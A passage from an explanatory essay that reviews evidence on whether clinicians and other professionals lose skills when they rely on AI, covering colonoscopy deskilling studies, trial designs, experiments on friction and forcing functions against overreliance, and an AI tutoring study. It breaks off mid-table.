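Somebody also has to judge whether the AI is good enough to trust. For the 2025 version of the study, physicians devised the Gatekeeper's rules and reviewed 508 of its responses. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves to check the Judge, and disagreed with it on five. Khosravi and Huo point out that once a hospital uses doctors and AI together on every case, nobody can see how either would have done alone. They propose randomly choosing some cases for a clinician to redo without AI and some for the AI to redo without a clinician. If the clinicians have lost the skill by then, the AI will do better in the comparison partly because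 they are out of practice. This is a strong reason to keep some people skilled, but not every doctor needs to be an evaluator.

Wachter could read a map before he let the skill go, but trainees haven't yet learned the skills they would be giving up. Chehade's younger colleagues never learned the older way of operating, and by his account that turned out well. But they had learned a different way of doing the same job and practised it on their own patients. A resident who approves an AI's diagnoses may not gain any skill in place of the one she missed. AAMCNews also describes a Danish study in which AI raised the tumour detection rate of experienced endoscopists by more than 12% but didn't significantly help inexperienced ones. Before a medical school stops teaching a skill, it should have evidence that doctors who never learned it do as well with AI as doctors who did.

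### A test for which skills to keep

A hospital or newsroom could decide which skills to keep by asking three questions about each one.

1. How often is the AI absent or wrong? The answer should be a number of occasions, because a low error rate can mislead. If an AI is wrong about one scan in 100, a radiologist who reads 50 a day meets an error every other day. The hospital should also check that she does better than the AI on those scans, since otherwise her skill won't help.
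2. How bad is the result if nobody can do the task? A wrong turn costs a commuter a few minutes, while a missed case of sepsis can kill.
3. How fast can someone relearn the skill? If it takes an afternoon, the employer can wait until the need arises. If it takes years, the employer has to decide in advance and will find a mistake hard to reverse.

A skill is worth regular practice when people will need it often enough, or badly enough, and can't recover it in time. The difficulty of recovering a skill in time is a reason for caution, because predictions about which jobs AI will take over can be wrong. Theo Zanos of Northwell Health reminded the conference that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted a decade earlier that AI would soon displace radiologists. According to Tanner, Zanos said the shortage of radiologists in hospitals is now worse than ever. If medical schools had stopped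 training radiologists, the shortage would be even worse.

The test might give these answers today, though they are rough judgments that will change as AI improves.

| Skill | AI absent or wrong | Harm if nobody can do it | Time to relearn | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a map, for a commuter | Rarely | A detour | Hours | Let it go |
| Typing out a recorded interview | Sometimes, but the reporter can replay the recording | Small, if she checks the quotations | Almost none | Let it go |
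| Matching a quotation with its source | Often enough to have cost reporters their jobs | A false quotation in print | Minutes | Require the check; no practice needed |
| Judging whether a leaked document is genuine | Hard to know, because each leak is different | A false story about a real person | Probably years | Keep it in a few reporters at least |
| Recognising sepsis in an emergency | Rarely absent, but there may be no time to wait for it | Death | Years | Keep it in every emergency doctor |
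| Diagnosing a rare disease from scratch | Less often wrong than doctors on published cases | Serious, but there is often time for another opinion | Years | Keep it in specialists, and teach it to trainees for now |

Whether people can safely let a skill go depends on their job as well as the skill. A mountain rescuer should keep reading maps, and a dermatologist may be able to forget much of what an emergency doctor must remember.

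People could accept this test and still disagree about how much friction to add, because they disagree about four questions of fact:

- Does unaided skill fade when AI does the work, and how quickly? If it barely fades, trained professionals need little extra practice.
- Do added steps help people catch the AI's errors, or do people mostly overrule correct answers?
- Does friction leave people more skilled afterwards, when the AI is gone?
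- How much do the steps cost in time and accuracy, and will busy people actually carry them out?

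## Does unaided skill fade when AI does the work?

The best evidence that experienced doctors get worse at a task after they start using AI for it comes from four colonoscopy clinics in Poland. A larger Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Most other studies cited on the subject tested doctors with the AI on, so they can't settle whether unaided skill fades.

### Four clinics in Poland

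During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the rate is a rough measure of skill. A doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as a doctor who finds all four, and the rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas.

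Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected polyps (growths on the bowel lining, including adenomas) on the screen during the examination. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

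The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a very serious one. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, though that could be chance. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable change.

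### What else could explain the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't by itself isolate the effect of AI, because several things changed in these clinics at once. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of these colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

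The later patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in only 15% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before the clinics introduced AI. However, they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and for 37% of patients the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown.

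Whether doctors examined a patient with AI depended on the date, so they can't have saved the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas.

The results from the AI days are harder to interpret because they fit two explanations. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that this kind of AI raises detection, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think instead that the doctors had become worse at searching and that the AI made up for only part of the loss.

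The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, where it may partly have been a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance, while the rate for the five female doctors fell by 15.1 points from a much higher start. Some of the doctors had performed few colonoscopies in the study, so these differences may not mean much, but they make it harder to believe that AI affected all the doctors similarly.

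Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if they forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine searching with them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The effect on the patient is the same in either case, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has forgotten needs practice, while one who has become less careful may only need a reminder that the AI is off.

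Specialists debated the result in letters to the journal, including one from Levartovsky and Kopylov and one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. The review also added the time of year to the possible explanations for that study's result.

### A Norwegian trial with the AI taken away

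Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial that did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp and judged it to be at least 5 mm across.

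| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The first and last columns show unaided performance, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. As a group, their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) looks unlikely if the two measures are comparable.

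The figures for the less experienced doctors are weaker evidence. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had also gained about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and the experienced ones performed their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about four months after the ones with AI. Any harm may have worn off by then. That would be good news about the doctors' underlying skill, but it wouldn't reassure a clinic that uses AI every day, because if the system failed one morning, its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

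The Norwegian and Polish results may differ for other reasons too. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish doctors had mainly begun to miss very small adenomas, which would fit the steady figure for advanced ones, the Norwegian measure wouldn't have detected the same problem.

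Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over the three years after the AI arrived. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster than before. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret, because doctors can learn a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

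Longer reliance may do more damage. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI, and accounting is very different from spotting growths on a screen, but no colonoscopy study has followed doctors for nearly as long.

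### Studies that tested people with the AI on

*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial often raised in discussions of deskilling, found that AI significantly helped only the experienced doctors. These doctors, who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 59.9% of patients when using AI and 47.3% without it. AAMCNews takes this to suggest that AI can enhance an experienced doctor's skill but may not replace the work of developing it.

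The trial can't support much of that, because it compared colonoscopies with and without AI over the same period. It measured how much AI helped at the time, but did not examine whether either group's unaided performance had changed since AI arrived. It is also unclear whether experts benefit more, since in Norway only the less experienced doctors improved with AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied American veterans' hospitals, some of which had received AI devices. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, having the devices available raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%, with gains at every skill level, but this figure also describes performance with AI available.

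A randomised trial at the University of Southern California has the same limitation. FindATrial's *Using AI to improve adenoma detection rates in gastroenterology trainees* describes a design that randomly assigns gastroenterology fellows (doctors training as specialists in digestive diseases) to rooms with or without AI and compares how many adenomas they find. Random assignment makes it a good test of whether AI helps trainees during a colonoscopy, but the researchers would have to test both groups later without AI to find out whether trainees learn less when they use it.

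*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better on measures of quality. This is a hopeful sign, but the study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. "Independent" may also mean only that the doctors worked without a supervisor, in which case they may still have used AI.

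The word "deskilling" causes confusion in radiology as well. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Italy to score COVID-19 lung damage from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with the AI's scores already on screen. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed with each other more. When the AI was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases.

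Savardi and colleagues then looked at cases where the AI was badly wrong. When its score was off by more than three points, the residents' scores were off by an average of 2.9 points with optional AI and 2.75 with the AI's scores always on the screen. The residents' errors stopped growing as the AI's errors grew, so they were not copying it blindly. The researchers describe this as resilience to deskilling, but they tested whether residents resisted overreliance while the AI was present. They did not test the residents without AI after a period of using it. The residents said that in practice they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own opinion, which is the AI-second order.

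### Confidence in checking answers

Finding polyps and scoring X-rays are visual tasks, so we learn little from them about whether people can still check a written claim or argument. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) come closer to that skill in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants could use ChatGPT to solve the same four maths problems, which ranged from "What is 20% of 150?" to maximising a business's profit within given limits.

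The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 75.0% (60 of 80 answers correct), 76.1% and 72.3% (60 of 83). These scores measure performance with AI available, so they can't show whether unaided skill declined.

Participants' confidence in their ability to check answers changed more. The share who said they could check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. For complex problems, it rose from 65% to 73%, then fell to 59%. Hümmer and colleagues see a growing gap between how much people use AI and how well they can verify its answers.

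But nobody tested whether the participants had become worse at checking. Some people left the study and others joined, there was no comparison group, and with about 20 people in a wave, one person's answer shifts a percentage by four or five points. Lower confidence might even be a good sign if people had learned how easily they miss ChatGPT's mistakes. They were overconfident about the hardest problem in the last wave, when 94% of those asked thought their solution was correct, although only 11 of 23 answers were. Measuring verification skill would have required giving people a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and seeing whether they could tell them apart without AI.

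### What clinicians fear

Many more clinicians worry about losing their skills than have taken part in studies of skill loss. Lenharo reports a survey of American health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. AAMCNews cites an industry survey in which nearly 75% of clinicians had similar concerns, but adds that there is little empirical evidence so far of widespread deskilling. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports a survey of how doctors who perform lung procedures see the risk.

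These surveys measure how much clinicians worry about losing skills, and clinicians may worry about a loss that never happens or fail to notice one that does. News coverage of the Polish study may also have increased their worry without affecting their skills. A hospital might use the percentages to judge whether its staff would accept regular practice without AI, but it can't use them to determine how much practice staff need.

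### A trial that would isolate deskilling

The Polish and Norwegian researchers compared doctors with their own earlier performance, but had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. Such a group would have experienced the same changes in season, patients and national policy, so any extra decline among the AI users would be much easier to attribute to AI.

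Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, turn this comparison into a formal definition. Their "skilling effect" at time t is

λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0) − Yᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)]

Here Yᵢₜ is doctor i's result at time t, and N is the number of doctors. The numbers in brackets show whether she had AI on each occasion (1) or not (0). The first term is her result at time t if she has had AI all along and has just lost it. The second is her result at that time if she had never had it. If a higher Y is better, a negative λ means deskilling and a positive λ means that doctors have learned from working with AI.

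Nobody can observe the same doctor with both histories, so Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign doctors to different schedules. They call the design a "stepped double wedge", because some doctors start using AI at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. With three months, it would need six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never has AI | Off | Off | Off |
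| Always has AI | On | On | On |
| Starts in month 2 | Off | On | On |
| Starts in month 3 | Off | Off | On |
| Stops in month 2 | On | Off | Off |
| Stops in month 3 | On | On | Off |

The researchers would estimate the skilling effect in month 2 by comparing doctors who have just stopped using AI with those who have not yet had it (the "never" group and the group due to start in month 3). All would be working without AI that month. The doctors who stop in month 2 also work without AI in month 3, so the trial could show whether a loss of skill wears off, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect.

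Randomising patients or days instead of doctors doesn't solve the problem, because the same doctor then works both with and without AI. If using AI changes how she works, her unaided cases no longer show how she would have done had she never used it. In the Polish clinics, AI looks helpful when days with and without it are compared over the same period, because the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without. Yet both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

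Their design has drawbacks. It needs at least two groups for every time period, so a trial with 12 monthly periods would need at least 24 doctors, one per group, and many more for a reliable answer. It also assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial and that one doctor's use of it doesn't affect her colleagues. Wang and Baiocchi developed the design for tools that give a single recommendation, which leaves out most uses of LLMs, though they think the same ideas apply.

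A simpler version might be possible where a health system already has AI in some hospitals. The American veterans' study covered 42 facilities with the devices and 97 without. If some of the 42 turned theirs off for a few months, researchers could compare their doctors with those at the 97 over the same period, to help account for changes in patients and working conditions.

*Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, listed on Clinical Trials Finder, describes a randomised University of Thessaly trial that has begun in Greece. It assigns residents to train with or without AI and later swaps the groups. The main measure is the adenoma miss rate, the share of adenomas that a doctor overlooks. This rate depends less than the detection rate does on how many patients have adenomas. If the researchers measure it with the AI off, the results at the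 end of the first year could show whether learning with AI leaves residents less able to work alone. But the trial plans to enrol only ten residents, so one or two unusually good ones could decide the result.

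## Do added steps help people catch AI errors?

Even if nobody's skill fades, a step that helps people notice wrong AI advice could protect patients and readers. Its effect on catching errors is also easier to test than deskilling. In an hour or so, researchers can put known errors into the advice, give only some participants the extra step, and count how many follow the wrong advice. These experiments measure performance with the AI present.

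### The carbohydrate experiment

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues knew of no design shown to reduce overreliance on AI. Doctors and judges are hard to recruit, so the researchers chose a task anyone could try. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look at photographs of meals, and analysed the answers of 199 participants. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

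A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead.

Each participant worked under two of six conditions, with 12 scored questions in each. One condition had no AI. In two others, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how closely its flavour matched. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation, but one required participants to answer first, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

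| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: ingredient and replacement both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: ingredient and replacement both right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

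When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced overreliance on its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. Overreliance on its complete answer fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance, although significantly more people got the whole answer right.

People with no AI still did best on the questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Seeing the wrong suggestion lowered people's accuracy on the ingredient choice by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points.

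Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, although only the required first answer made everyone do the task alone. As far as the experiment could show, waiting 30 seconds helped about as much as committing to an answer. If the people who had to answer first started out as accurate as those with no AI, many of them chose the right ingredient and then gave it up when the AI suggested a different one.

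The forcing designs did not make people more accurate overall. People did better when the AI was wrong, but the averages suggest they did slightly worse when it was right, choosing the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. That difference may be chance, but people who learn to doubt an AI could easily start doubting its correct answers too.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations. They also trusted them a little less and were a little less keen to use them, though these differences were not significant. Yet people resisted wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred might therefore pick the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

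Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition) and split them in half by their answers. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half that enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the ingredient alone, the two halves improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). Although the half that enjoyed thinking more gained more on the full task, it was the only one that liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the plain explanations.

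### Questions about the AI's plan

Later designs were meant to make people think about something more specific. One leaves gaps in the AI's explanation for the user to fill in. In two experiments from 2025, with 264 and 210 participants, these partial explanations did better than the baseline but no better than full explanations, so designers have little reason to prefer them, at least for catching errors.

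People accept wrong AI answers partly because checking takes effort, and they weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. In five maze experiments with 731 participants, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money on offer all affected overreliance. A forced wait delays people from accepting an answer but doesn't make the answer easier to check.

Long AI drafts are especially hard to check. Many AI tools now show a plan, which is a list of proposed steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find mistakes. Their 214 participants each reviewed five AI plans and the drafts based on them. Some tasks resembled newsroom work, such as summarising a news article and tidying up city council minutes. Three of the plans contained one planted error each (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps),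 which carried over into the draft.

After a first look at the draft, participants did one of four things:

- One group answered a question about assumptions. They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step.
- Another group answered "what if" questions. They picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question.
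- The remaining group just pressed a button marked "Proceed".

Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. Ghosh and colleagues counted participants as overreliant if they accepted a draft with an error.

The group with the assumptions question overrelied least and the "what if" group most, and the difference between them was statistically significant. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just pressed "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but its comparisons show only that this question worked better than the "what if" question.

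A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. In this analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of accurate feedback, although the assumptions group was more accurate on average. Drafts with errors also appeared easier to judge than clean ones, while the averages show the opposite. One possible explanation is that the analysis swapped right and wrong answers. If so, it would support the assumptions question.

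Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether the questions helped. People who answered both kinds found them the most helpful but were not significantly better at judging the drafts.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people think aloud while working through some of the tasks. The questions often led participants to reopen the source documents, including some who had barely looked at them before. One participant, asked about assumptions, realised that the AI's plan relied on information that wasn't in the source. Reopening the source is a check-it-yourself step that a newsroom could ask for without asking about the plan.

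### Trained doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial from Lahore, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both for each case.

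Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant belonged to scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with error-free advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice, so the gap was probably larger in the other three.

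The trial had no forcing function. It shows that trained doctors who are free to ignore an LLM can still be misled by it. Because all the doctors had taken the training and had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

The next trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. Its 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could again consult as they wished. These physicians also had AI training, at least ten hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors, and this time both groups received them.

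One group saw the recommendations alone, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, included to give doctors a realistic idea of how often to expect mistakes. The second cue was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Qazi and colleagues based the rating on the average from three LLMs of different families.

The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to nearly as large as the 14-point loss in the first trial. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how much of that loss the cues would undo, because the second trial used different doctors and a newer ChatGPT, and had no group with error-free advice. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light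 from that of the accuracy figure. Because the score covers the doctors' reasoning as a whole, it doesn't show how many errors they caught.

### What a traffic light asks of a doctor

The traffic light directs a person's attention, as do the coloured highlights that researchers from MIT and Accenture tested on AI-written text. The light isn't a check-it-yourself step, because other AI models produce it and it gives the doctor no unaided practice. When it is red, she may stop and work out the diagnosis herself, but she hasn't had to notice that anything was wrong.

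Reassurance from an AI could even make a radiologist less careful. Chiara Natali, Federico Cabitza and a sociologist spent 18 months studying how 17 radiologists and residents worked with two AI programs that detect abnormalities. Senior radiologists recalled times when the AI's reassurance had weakened a concern of their own. These recollections don't show how often this happens or whether patients were harmed.

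The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it is, because three other LLMs had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other LLMs trained on similar text may make the same one, and the wrong answer would then get a green light. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder test.

### Second thoughts about spine X-rays

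Natali and Cabitza also tested some of their frictional designs on doctors. In two of their experiments, 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays.

One experiment changed the AI-second workflow by leaving out the AI's answer. The doctor recorded a diagnosis, and the program then showed her three similar X-rays from past patients whose diagnoses were known. Two supported her diagnosis and one supported a different one. She could then change her diagnosis.

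Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be chance. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 decisions, correcting 11 errors and introducing 5. Six of the ten specialists improved, but none of the six residents did, even though the residents found the old X-rays more useful.

In this design, doctors first diagnosed every case unaided. But they had no AI diagnosis to follow or reject, unlike the 70 clinicians in the trial that compared the AI-first and AI-second workflows. The 11 corrections were therefore to the doctors' own errors, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the step would help them catch errors made by an AI.

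In the other experiment, the doctor saw the AI's answer first, along with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. She then saw two similar X-rays for which the AI had given the same answer, correctly for one and incorrectly for the other. The aim was to make her consider how far she could trust the AI on this kind of image.

Doctors changed about 4% of their decisions after seeing the pair, more often for the worse. Some experienced doctors abandoned correct answers. Overall accuracy fell slightly, though this too could be chance. Experienced doctors still rated the extra X-rays as more useful than junior doctors did.

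The design may have failed because one past success and one past failure give the doctor conflicting evidence about whether to trust the AI. The examples are a reminder that the AI can be wrong, but they give little help in judging whether it is wrong in the current case. The traffic light in Lahore at least distinguished between cases.

Sometimes there may be little overreliance to correct. In another study by the same team, 16 orthopaedic doctors read 18 X-rays unaided, then again three weeks later with an AI's answers and explanatory maps. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, better than the AI's own 77%, and they showed no general tendency to accept its wrong answers. No group read the X-rays twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time. Still, these doctors seem to have combined the AI's judgment with their own quite well without any forcing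 function, so slowing them down might have achieved very little.

Natali and her colleagues have also studied what radiologists think of friction. Eleven radiologists in southern Switzerland tried two prototypes on MRI scans, one that suggested a single diagnosis and one that offered three or four with evidence for each. They gave the version with several diagnoses a median score of 5.0 out of 5 for fit with their work, compared with 3.4 for the single answer, and found it no harder to use. Professionals may accept friction more readily when it gives them something to reason about than when it only delays them. The study didn't measure whether the radiologists caught more errors.

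Other evidence suggests that they might not. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues that compared ways of presenting an LLM's advice to radiologists. A list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, although doctors are used to such lists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped the radiologists judge when to rely on the LLM. The Swiss prototype added evidence to its list, which may make a difference, but showing doctors several answers does not guarantee that they will weigh them.

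### From planted errors to ordinary work

The clearest gains came from the carbohydrate task, where a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the second Lahore trial, where half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. These error rates are far higher than most people would tolerate in a tool they use every day. In the plan-checking study, three of the five drafts contained errors.

A more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to doubt. If the averages from the carbohydrate task held for an AI that was wrong on 5 of every 100 questions, people using the forcing designs would gain about one correct answer among those 5 and lose between four and five among the other 95. The loss is uncertain because the five-point difference behind it may be due to chance. A hospital might still accept this exchange if a missed error could kill someone and an unnecessary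 doubt only led to another test. For routine work, the estimate supports using forcing functions sparingly, as Zhai proposes.

These sessions were also short. The carbohydrate task took 15 minutes on average, and the doctors in the first Lahore trial had 75 minutes. Testing La Rosa and Beretta's worry that people get used to friction would take a much longer study.

The experiments show that some added steps can reduce the number of wrong suggestions people follow during a session. People still miss many errors, and the benefit depends a good deal on which step they get. Asking people to answer first has not yet proved better at reducing these mistakes than simpler kinds of friction, so the case for preferring check-it-yourself steps has to rest mainly on their effect on skill.

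None of these experiments shows that anyone kept a skill. A doctor who catches an error because a light turned red may be no better at finding the next one without the light. Some participants in the carbohydrate experiment may have worked without AI right after using a forcing design, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't analyse them separately. Even if they had, a difference after a few minutes' practice would be weak evidence about a doctor who uses AI for years.

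## Does friction leave people more skilled afterwards?

In the error-catching experiments, making people answer first worked no better than making them wait. Answering first could still be worthwhile if it leaves people better at the task once the AI is gone. To test this, researchers have to take the AI away and give people new problems.

### Why the AI has to be off

Macnamara and colleagues predicted that people who practise with an AI would score higher than others during practice but lower once the AI was removed. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), AI repeatedly raises scores in controlled experiments while people are using it but leaves their later unaided scores flat or lower, depending a good deal on how they interact with it. Friction might do the opposite, lowering scores during practice and raising them afterwards. If so, it would look like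 a failure in a study that measured scores only while people had the AI.

The experiment also needs a group that practises without AI. If people who practised with hints beat people who practised with full answers, the hints may have helped them learn, or the full answers may have harmed the other group's skills. Only a comparison with the group that had no AI can distinguish these explanations.

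It can be hard to stop people from using AI during an unaided test. In the first pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could check recordings of people's screens.

### A tutor that answers and a tutor that hints

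The largest of these experiments, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

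The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model (GPT-4) but had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Practice method | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
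|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
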